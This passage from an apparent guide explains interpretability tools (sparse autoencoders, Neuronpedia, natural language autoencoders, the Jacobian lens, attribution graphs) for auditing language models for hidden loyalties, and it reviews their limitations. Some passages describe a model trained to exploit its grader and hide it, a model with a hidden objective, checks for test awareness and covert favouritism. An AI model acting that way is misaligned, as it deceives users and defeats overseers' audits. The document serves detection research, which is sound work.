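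Even a well-matched SAE changes the model slightly when the auditor inserts it. The JumpReLU version of the example loses the small "company name" part, which lowers the probability of "Yes" from 62% to 59% before anyone has edited a feature. SAELens's `use_error_term` option adds the missing part back, so that any change in the answer comes from the edit. The option is off in the guide's basic examples, and an auditor who leaves it off may attribute the effect of the reconstruction error to a feature.

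### Training one

Anyone who can edit a configuration file can start a SAELens training run. The user specifies the model, the hook point, a text collection, the number of features, a sparsity setting and a learning rate. According to the SAELens guide, training a decent SAE for a real model typically takes hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics card. The run will nearly always produce a dictionary of features, but its quality depends on the settings.

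An SAE can only learn features for concepts that appear in its training text and are represented at the chosen layer. An SAE trained on English web pages may have no feature for something that an assistant does only in Chinese conversations. Width matters because a model almost certainly represents more concepts than any SAE has features, and a narrow SAE merges concepts that often occur together.

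Sparsity may be the hardest setting to get right. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. A TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. Nobody knows the right k for a real model. SAELens defaults to 100, and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) recommends 50 to 150 as a compromise between tasks that favour different values.

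A beginner will find that experts disagree about the learning rate. Stevens, a researcher who published training notes, reports that Anthropic reduces the rate to zero over the last fifth of training, OpenAI does not reduce it, and Google raises it gradually at the start. According to the SAELens guide, JumpReLU's original loss needs about 2 billion training tokens to work well, about sixteen times as many as the guide's first sample run uses. SAEs also often train badly in bfloat16, a compact number format, according to the guide, and the developers aren't sure why.

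People who tried to build lasers from circuit diagrams failed because of details like these. SAE trainers have one advantage, because a dictionary published with SAELens comes with a file of its training settings, including any that its maker didn't realize were important. The guide advises beginners to copy one of these files and to ask on a Slack channel when they get stuck. Copying works best when the new dictionary is for a similar model and layer.

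### Dead, split and absorbed features

A dead feature never becomes active. If 4,000 of a dictionary's 16,384 features are dead, only 12,384 are usable. SAELens plots dead features during training, and its documentation suggests raising the L1 penalty gradually, since a heavy penalty at the start can switch features off before they have learned anything. The number of dead features also depends on the hook point. They are common on attention outputs, which occupy only about 60% of the available dimensions, according to the documentation for another SAE library, OpenMOSS's *Sparse Autoencoder (SAE)*.

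A feature that does not activate during a test may just be rare, however. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, counted a feature as dead after 10 million tokens without activation. Someone who tests a dictionary on a few thousand sentences could easily discard the one feature for a small company because none of the sentences mentions that company.

Splitting happens when a wider dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. A feature for "praise of this company" might become separate features for praise of its products, its staff and its share price. Each may be easy to understand, but an auditor who finds and switches off just the first will remove only part of the favouritism towards the company, and may conclude that the feature was not responsible.

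Absorption is harder to spot. Every pig is a mammal, so a text about pigs should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. The SAE can activate fewer features by building the mammal part into "pig" and leaving "mammal" off. As Karvonen and colleagues explain, the "mammal" feature then means "mammal except pig". They give the example of a feature for words starting with S that works on 95% of such words and fails on the rest for no apparent reason.

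In an audit, a feature for praising a company could fail to activate whenever the text names the company's best-known product, because a feature for that product has absorbed it. The auditor would then see zero activation on the prompts that matter most. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore caution that an inactive feature does not show that the information is absent.

The training curves don't directly show splitting or absorption, and the reconstruction may look excellent even when they occur. Finding them takes deliberate tests, such as listing twenty examples that should activate a feature and checking which ones don't.

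### Do better scores mean better features?

Most designers of SAEs have judged them by how well they rebuild activations with a given number of active features. A common measure, loss recovered, compares the model's next-token prediction error in three conditions:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's normal error, H₀ is its error with the activations set to zero, and H* is its error with the SAE's reconstruction in their place. If these are 2.5, 10 and 2.8, the SAE recovers 96% of the performance lost by zeroing them. But a useless dictionary can also score high. An SAE with unlimited features could reconstruct the activations perfectly by storing every vector as its own entry and activating one at a time, without explaining anything about them.

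Karvonen and colleagues therefore built SAEBench, which measures SAEs in eight ways, and used it on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. One measure is loss recovered, and others test whether single features match known concepts, how much absorption occurs, and whether editing one fact leaves related facts unchanged (for instance, making the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak). Better reconstruction did not reliably improve results on these tests. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse at reconstruction but much better at separating concepts. Wider dictionaries improved reconstruction but worsened absorption in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

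Some of that evidence has since weakened. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of SAEBench's tests, including a newer version of one, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them, both of which had favoured Matryoshka. On one, which measures how well an SAE can remove a misleading association, a perfect artificial dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 imperfect ones. On the other, SAEs scored lower the longer they trained. Chanin also compared four close variants of one design using three random seeds (the starting numbers for training), and on many of the tests a different variant scored highest with each seed. Someone who chooses between two similar dictionaries based on a small difference in score may therefore be choosing at random.

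No one can check a dictionary against the true features of a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, therefore generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features, some correlated and some arranged in hierarchies like pig and mammal. They scored how well each SAE feature's activity matched its closest true feature using F1, which accounts for both missed activations and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect match. Matryoshka SAEs did best, which supports SAEBench's ranking with a different method, but their score peaked at about 0.88. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, averaged 0.97.

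Matching Pursuit reconstructed activations best but had poor features. As the true directions overlapped more, its reconstruction improved while its features got worse. Real models are unlikely to be easier, since the artificial data had exactly the linear structure that SAEs assume. SynthSAEBench is part of SAELens, and training an SAE on it takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 GPU, so newcomers can practise quickly and check their results against a known answer.

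### Would a second run find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in random seed. The SAEs shared only 30% of their features when trained with dictionaries of 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

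Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a counterpart in another and averaged the similarity of their directions, where 1 means identical. TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small research model, scored about 0.80, which is the similarity of two directions 37 degrees apart. The two results also conflict on design, since Paulo and Belrose found TopK more dependent on the seed than the L1 version. Part of the gap is probably because Song and colleagues used a dictionary an eighth of the size and chose the settings that gave the most consistent features. The measures also differ, and an average of 0.80 can include many poor matches.

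The four-number model shows how two runs can produce different features that are equally valid. "Praise" and "company name" together cover the first two entries of the vector. A second SAE could cover them with (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) instead, and 0.8 of each would describe the same vector just as exactly. Its features would match the first pair with a similarity of 0.8, but neither would mean "praise". Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found this pattern in real SAEs, where some features did not reappear in a second run but the small group of dimensions they reflected did.

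They also found that stable features carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Song and colleagues likewise measured a similarity of 0.96 for the most frequently active features and 0.51 for the rarest. This helps someone studying common behaviour, but a covert loyalty to one politician might depend on a feature that is active in very few texts, and a second run is least likely to reproduce such features. An auditor who finds one should look for it in another dictionary for the same layer, if one exists.

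### When the assistant has no dictionary of its own

People publish fine-tuned assistants far more often than SAEs for them, so the first thing to look for is an SAE made for a closely related model. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of SAEs and transcoders, a related tool, with more than 64 million features in total for ten Gemma 3 models. It covers both base models, which only continue text, and the instruction-tuned versions that answer users. For many other model families, only the base model has an SAE.

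By overall measures, an SAE trained on a base model transfers well to fine-tuned versions of that model. *Gemma Scope* reports that base-model SAEs raised the prediction error of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B almost as little as SAEs trained on that model did. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), inserting a Gemma Scope SAE raised prediction error by 0.863 in the base Gemma 2 2B and by 0.886 in the chat version, which are nearly equal but large increases. *DLM-Scope* (2026) found good transfer at all but the deepest layer of a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. OpenAI's persona study relied on this kind of transfer, applying an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the base version of GPT-4o, to fine-tuned versions.

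These averages can hide the loss of what fine-tuning added. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared base SAEs for Gemma with versions trained further on chat conversations. Their prediction errors were similar, but the base SAE rebuilt the direction for refusing harmful requests with a similarity of 0.86, against 0.98 for the chat version. A similarity of 0.86 means that about a quarter of the direction, by squared length, is missing. A possible explanation, from *Gemma Scope*, is that fine-tuning mostly changes the strength of existing features and adds a few new ones that barely affect next-token prediction. If a secret loyalty were one of the new ones, the base SAE would have no feature for it, and the loyalty would end up in the reconstruction error or spread thinly over unrelated features.

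An auditor can still learn something by running the same prompts through the base model and the assistant and comparing the feature activations from one unchanged dictionary. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses SAEs in this way. Because the dictionary stays fixed, any change in a feature's activation must come from the model. If the reconstruction error rises sharply in the assistant on some prompts, those prompts deserve a closer look because they may involve something the dictionary cannot express.

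Someone with more computing power can continue training the base SAE on chat conversations, as in the refusal study, or train a new SAE on the assistant, since SAELens can load the assistant directly from Hugging Face. A crosscoder, another variant of the SAE, learns one dictionary for both models and shows which features appear only in the assistant. But *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to the assistant, so a beginner could mistake an ordinary concept for a planted one.

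An auditor with a definite suspicion may not need a dictionary. In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a probe when the target is known, or with a direction taken straight from the activations when the aim is to change the output. To find a direction for favouritism towards a company, an auditor would collect a few hundred texts that praise it and a few hundred that criticise it, then subtract one set's average activation from the other's. In one benchmark they cite, which tested making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language, directions found this way scored 84.5 and SAE features 42.3, although the two methods used different layers. They find SAEs more worthwhile for exploring, when nobody knows which concept to look for. For example, a user who suspects that an assistant serves someone, but has no idea whom, needs a dictionary whose entries they can search.

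## What can Neuronpedia show a person who writes no code?

Neuronpedia lets anyone with a browser read, search and intervene on the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) without loading a model or training anything. It also draws attribution graphs, which trace the features that led to an answer. The site holds more than five terabytes of activations, labels and other data. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it, and researchers at universities and companies trained many of its SAEs.

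### One feature page

Each feature has its own page, with a link that visitors can share. A language model usually writes the feature's label, such as "praise of a company", and visitors can check the label against the rest of the page.

The top activations are the passages in a large collection of text on which the feature was strongest. If they all praise companies, the label "praise for companies" fairly describes at least the feature's strongest activations.

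The top logits are the words that the feature makes more or less likely. They come from applying the logit lens to the feature's direction instead of to an activation. In the four-number model, "praise" is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), so each unit of it raises the logit of "Yes" by 1.0 and that of "No" by 0.4. If a word's stored vector were (−1, 0, 0, 0), its logit would fall by 0.6 and it would appear among the suppressed words. Like the logit lens, these lists tend to be less useful in early layers.

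Activation density is the share of tokens on which a feature is active at all. A feature active on one token in five is very unlikely to represent a single company.

The live test runs a sentence the visitor enters through the model and shows how strongly the feature activates at each token. The visitor could try praise of the company, criticism of it, praise of a competitor and praise of a cake. If praise of the cake activates the feature as strongly as praise of the company, the label is too narrow.

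### Finding a feature and steering with it

Visitors can search more than 50 million features in two ways. One compares the meaning of a search phrase with the features' labels, so its results can only be as good as those labels. The other runs a text through the model and lists the features that respond most strongly. A user with no particular feature in mind could use this second search on one of the assistant's odd replies.

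Steering adds a feature's direction to the model's activations as it writes:

h → h + αd

Here h is the residual vector, d is the feature's direction and α is the strength. A negative α weakens the feature. The table shows this for the "praise" direction in the four-number model, first on the question about the company's customers and then on a factual question to which the model normally answers "No" with 95% probability.

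| Strength α | "Yes" to the company question | "Yes" to the factual question |
|---|---|---|
| −1.12 | 46% | 2% |
| 0 | 62% | 5% |
| 2 | 85% | 14% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 95% |

At a strength of 10, the model outputs "Yes" to nearly everything. The added vector is more than eight times as long as the one the model computed, so the question barely affects the output. A real model steered this hard often repeats itself or produces nonsense. A beginner who sees the assistant praise a company heavily at high strength learns very little about how it behaves without steering.

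The site also lets visitors set the temperature, which controls how random the wording is, and the seed, which fixes the random choices. Two answers can differ by chance alone, so trying several seeds helps show whether the feature caused a change.

Chanin and colleagues describe a demonstration that doesn't require visitors to choose a feature. Visitors send the same chat to two versions of Llama 70B, one unaltered and one with its activations capped along the Assistant Axis, a direction that tracks how far a model has drifted from its usual assistant character. The capped version is less prone to harmful or flattering replies, though Chanin and colleagues call it "not unbreakable" and invite people to attack it. The demonstration probably wouldn't reveal a model's loyalty to the company that made it, since a model can favour its maker while staying in character.

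### Which models does the site cover?

In November 2026, Neuronpedia's list of models included Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Olmo 3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, gpt-oss-20B and Llama 3.3 70B. It did not include Kimi K2 Thinking or GLM-5.2, two of the open models CAISI examined. Coverage also varies widely. Gemma 3 has a large suite of SAEs and transcoders, but several Qwen models have an SAE for only one middle layer.

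If Neuronpedia doesn't list a model, a visitor can study the closest relative it does list, but that relative may lack whatever fine-tuning added. Like NDIF, the site runs its own copies of models, so a visitor can't use it to check a particular downloaded copy. People with some technical skill can contribute a dictionary or work on their own computer instead. Neuronpedia's July 2026 newsletter mentions InterpKit, a community Python toolkit meant to work with any model, which now has a point-and-click interface for most of its functions.

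### How the site gets its labels, and what they miss

A language model writes each automatic label from texts that activate the feature strongly. The label's score measures how well another model can use it to predict the feature's activity on new texts. Scoring costs even more than labelling. Lin and Chanin (2026) admit in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that many of the settings are "vibes-based", including the wording of the request and which data the labelling model sees.

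The strongest examples can give a misleading picture of a feature. They show what activates it, but not which similar texts leave it inactive. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this gap in four steps:

1. Collect 15 short passages that activate a feature, ten of them the strongest and five chosen from the rest with a preference for higher activation.
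2. Show them to GPT-4.1-mini, without any label, and ask for ten new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the new texts through the model.
4. Count the share that activate the feature. This is its sensitivity.

The labels were left out. Including them made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

The main test used a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. From a sample of 10,000 features, 2,061 were common and simple enough to test. Most did well, but of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. A feature with a sensitivity of 0.2 doesn't activate on eight out of ten texts where a reader would expect it to.

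To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare them with the originals without knowing which were which. The judges called 79% of the texts that had failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it.

Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The more specific features in a larger dictionary are therefore less reliable. The study excluded any feature with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, so it does not cover the rare features that a covert loyalty might depend on.

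About 6% of the well-labelled features missed at least half of the texts they should have caught. That is tolerable for browsing, but a visitor who sees one inactive feature and concludes that the assistant isn't praising the company is more likely to be wrong than the label's score suggests. The visitor can check the feature by writing ten sentences that should activate it and entering them in the live test, which takes a few minutes and needs no code.

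### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Neuronpedia added a tool that describes activations in whole paragraphs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says the method "does speak for itself", unlike SAEs and attribution graphs, which need trained researchers to interpret their output.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one as follows:

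1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a model would need to have in mind to predict the next words.
2. One copy, the verbalizer, learns to produce these descriptions from the activation at the end of each snippet. The other, the reconstructor, learns to turn a description back into the activation.
3. The verbalizer then writes its own explanations of new activations, and the reconstructor tries to recover each activation from the text alone.
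4. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer when the recovered activation is close to the original, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the same examples.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where ĥ is the recovered activation and h̄ is the average one. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect recovery scores 1. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

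Nothing in this procedure rewards the verbalizer for accurate explanations, so the evidence that they are often accurate has to come from elsewhere. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit before the model had begun the second line. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the explanation and changed related words too. They then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations and steered the model with the difference between them. The model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and some lines were garbled ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat").

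A second case is more impressive because evidence from outside the model, in its training data, supported the NLA's explanations. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations indicated that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. Researchers later found faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

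NLAs can also reveal information that a model doesn't report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B about the native language of people who wrote English essays. The model usually did better when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the essays.

Neuronpedia launched the tool with Anthropic's NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. A visitor chats with one of the models, clicks on a token and reads the explanation. Much of the explanation is false. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge compare each claim in an explanation with the text the model had read. Another judge saw only the explanation and answered questions about that text, such as its topic or tense.

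| NLA | Questions answered correctly | Claims the text contradicts or doesn't support | Share of the explanation they take up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

An explanation can be mostly wrong and still useful because its errors tend to stay on topic. Given a text about Korean historical records, Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for the Opus 4.6 version of the NLA, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for names and 24% for details. Anyone auditing a model for loyalty to a company should therefore be wary of company names in the explanations, even though a name is what they most want to find.

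A good reconstruction score doesn't help much here. The same study trained an NLA for a small Qwen model on deliberately false descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for the normal version, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. This may be partly because explanations usually name the last token correctly, which alone accounts for much of the reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the broader point that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Yet users mainly rely on this score, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out.

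More training does not clearly reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing had more success with a short final phase in which an AI judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used the judge throughout training, the explanations became vague.

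Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether an NLA could detect that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor their improved design helped. They suspect that activations contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. A visitor who wants to know something of this type, such as whether the model would have been as kind about a competitor, can find out more directly by changing the name in the prompt.

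### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, arrived on the site in July 2026 and returns single words. It corrects a weakness of the logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, construct it in three steps:

1. Run about a thousand ordinary texts through the model. At each layer, calculate how a tiny change in the residual vector would alter the final vector, at the same token and at later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian.
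2. Average the tables over all texts and positions, which gives one matrix, J, for each layer.
3. To read an activation, multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual last steps:

lens(hℓ) = softmax(W · norm(Jℓ hℓ))

With no correction (J equal to the identity matrix), the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. In the four-number model, the vector after attention was (0.7, −0.1, 0.3, 0.4), and neither "Yes" nor "No" uses the fourth entry. If the rest of the model adds, on average, half of the fourth entry to the first, the J-lens includes that addition and raises the logit of "Yes" from 0.65 to 0.85.

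Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents "spider" in its middle layers, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. A harder test used the same swap, such as France for China, across questions about capitals, languages and continents. The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when applied at double strength.

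The basic reading also works on a small open model. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, repeated the spider example with Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" topped the list in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

In a result directly relevant to hidden loyalties, Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading system and hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-lens lists even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared for a normal model, and the logit lens did not show either word.

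The J-lens has gaps that matter for an audit:

- It has one direction per token, so it cannot show a name that the vocabulary splits into pieces. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a little-known politician's surname might be unrecognisable.
- The words come without relations. "Company", "criticism" and "avoid" could describe an assistant that is dodging criticism or a user who is asking about it.
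- In roughly the first third of the layers the lists are mostly noise, and even in the middle some make no sense.
- A word can be present without affecting the answer. "Spanish" appeared while the model was reading a Spanish passage, and swapping it for "French" changed the famous author it named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the task was to continue the passage, the model carried on in Spanish regardless.

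By July, Neuronpedia had J-lenses ready for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B. Visitors can make swaps on the site, though these are easy to overdo in smaller models. The site's newsletter advises changing fewer layers in those models. In October, Neuronpedia announced an improved J-lens, the J++ lens, on its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

### Does plain language remove the need for judgement?

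Neuronpedia removes some of the skill barrier. Users don't have to work out what a numbered feature stands for, and a newcomer can use an NLA or a J-lens to form a reasonable suspicion within minutes. The judgements they still have to make are harder to notice, because an English sentence looks more like a finding than a list of numbers does.

Anthropic's researchers still had several judgments to make when they used NLAs to check whether Claude suspected it was being tested. Many explanations mentioned exams or benchmarks only because the text resembled one, so two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand to check the AI grader that would count the real cases. They also had to choose which tokens to examine. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens about each activation, which makes it impractical to cover a long reply, so they sampled 50 tokens from each reply. In one test, this sampling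 detected suspicion less often than reading what the model had written. The choice of layer also mattered. On a model with a hidden objective, NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur over several tokens. They also check important findings with another method. A beginner can do the first two immediately. Claims about the text are easy to check against the text on the screen, but nothing there can verify a claim about the model's reasoning, such as "the assistant is protecting the company's reputation".

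Visitors can edit both sides of an NLA chat, which gives them one good control. They can replace the company's name with a competitor's and reread the explanation at the same token. If "protecting the company's reputation" appears for both companies, the model may be polite about businesses in general, or the verbalizer may produce that phrase for any corporate topic. If it appears only for the first company, across several tokens and several wordings of the question, the suspicion is worth testing by intervention.

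## How do circuit-tracing tools build an attribution graph, and what is left to its reader?

A feature's label, or a paragraph from a natural language autoencoder, describes one moment in a model's computation but doesn't show whether that moment affected the answer. An attribution graph is meant to show this by diagramming which features led to one output word on one prompt, how much each contributed, and through which other features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, introduced the version that the open tools follow.

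### Replacing the MLPs

MLPs make it hard to divide the credit for an answer among features. Doubling an MLP's input doesn't simply double its output, and the effect of one feature depends on which others are present, so no feature has a fixed share of the output.

A transcoder avoids this problem. It has an encoder and a decoder, like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Each feature then represents a small part of the MLP's computation. It detects one direction in the input and, when active, adds another direction to the output.

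A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP. Ameisen and colleagues prefer a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

aℓ = JumpReLU(Eℓ xℓ)

ŷℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ aℓ

A transcoder uses encoder weights to turn the residual vector at a layer into feature activations, then uses decoder weights to predict the MLP output from them. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the predicted outputs of later layers. This makes the graphs shorter, because models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in layer 1. The drawback is that the real model may well use the longer chain.

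Replacing all the MLPs with transcoders produces a replacement model. The best one for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, and its most likely next word matched the original's in 50% of test cases. The test excluded words that the original predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence. A replacement model that differs this often can't explain much about the original, so for each prompt the tool adds an error node at every layer and token, which supplies the exact difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction.

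The corrected version, called the local replacement model, gives the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the transcoders are good. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the error nodes make up for whatever the transcoders miss, so even a terrible transcoder would produce an exact match.

### The arithmetic of one arrow

Two parts of the model still mix everything together: the attention weights, and the division by the vector's spread in each normalisation step. The tool records both during the real run and treats them as constants. The input to any feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution becomes an arrow, or edge, in the graph:

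A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The source feature's activation is a(s), and w(s→t) is how much each unit of that activation adds to the target's input. The weight includes every route that doesn't pass through another feature, both directly along the residual stream and through attention heads. For the direct route, the weight is the dot product of the direction the source writes and the direction the target reads.

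Suppose a "well-known brand" feature writes the vector (0.5, 0.25, 0, 0) for each unit of activation, and a "praise" feature in a later layer reads the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). The weight between them is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5. If the brand feature has an activation of 4 and the praise feature's total input is 5, the brand feature contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 of that 5.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution to "praise" |
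|---|---|---|---|
| "Well-known brand" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Customer service" | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| "Complaint" | 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Error node | – | – | 2.0 |
| Total | | | 5.0 |

The numbers are invented, but a real graph consists of thousands of such sums, with the prompt's tokens as further sources. Readers can use these sums to predict the effects of changes. Here, switching off the brand feature should lower the input to "praise" from 5 to 3. The error node contributes as much as the brand feature, but it can't be traced further back because it has no incoming arrows, and nobody can read what it stands for.

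### Pruning, and how much the error nodes take up

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, the software ignores the signs and scales each node's inputs so that they add up to 1. The brand feature's share of "praise" is 2.0 out of 6.6, or 30%. It then adds up the influence along paths of every length:

B = S + S² + S³ + …

where S is the table of shares. If "praise" provides half of the input to "Yes", the brand feature has an influence of 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15 by that route. A direct edge that makes up another 10% of the input to "Yes" would bring it to 0.25.

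By default, the software keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary, but the choice matters. They pruned one graph at four levels, using a prompt about the acronym of an invented security group. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' inputs that doesn't come from error nodes, counting everything pruned as error.

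| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

An auditor looking for a faint influence, such as a slight preference for one company, should keep more nodes than the default setting does, even though this makes the diagram more crowded.

The replacement score is stricter than completeness, which counts partial explanations. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the replacement score as the fraction of influence from the prompt's tokens to the answer that passes through no error node. If every node in a three-step chain gets 30% of its input from error nodes, completeness is 0.70 but the replacement score is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34.

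Ameisen and colleagues' 10-million-feature transcoder for the 18-layer model scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement on a prompt ending "Examiner interviews are available via", where the answer is "telephone". So even with a very large dictionary and an ordinary sentence, 39% of the influence came from or through parts of the graph that a reader can't interpret. Per-layer transcoders scored nearly the same on completeness (0.78) but only 0.37 on replacement, probably because their longer chains give errors more chances to enter. Newer designs help a little. Over 100 prompts, the design in *Cross-Layer TopK* raised the replacement score by 0.04 over a version that fixes the number of active features in each layer.

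Attribution graphs can be far less informative for obfuscated prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request written in scrambled capitals, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. An auditor might well have the same problem with a hidden behaviour that responds to an odd trigger phrase.

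### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known graph comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a 30-million-feature transcoder. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin from its training text.

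The graph contains both a two-step route to "Austin" and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which promote "Austin". Features for the word "capital" also activate features that push the model to name a capital, and these promote "Austin" too.

The attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its findings on the original model by weakening groups of features. They also replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) shows that users can repeat such tests on Google's Gemma 2 2B without writing code.

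| Change | Model | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken "Dallas" | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Other state capitals |
| Weaken "say a capital" | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Words that are not capitals |
| Weaken "capital" | Gemma 2 2B | Texas |
| Weaken "Texas" | Gemma 2 2B | Albany, the capital of New York |
| Add "California" | Gemma 2 2B | Sacramento |
| Swap "Texas" for "California" | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Sacramento |

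Lin notes that the Gemma results don't prove the explanation but calls them "pretty strong evidence", which seems fair. The results support the order of the steps much better than the size of each effect. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, made the swap in Gemma by multiplying the Texas features by −4 and setting the California ones to ten times their original strength. The probability of "Austin", originally the top answer, fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer with 30%.

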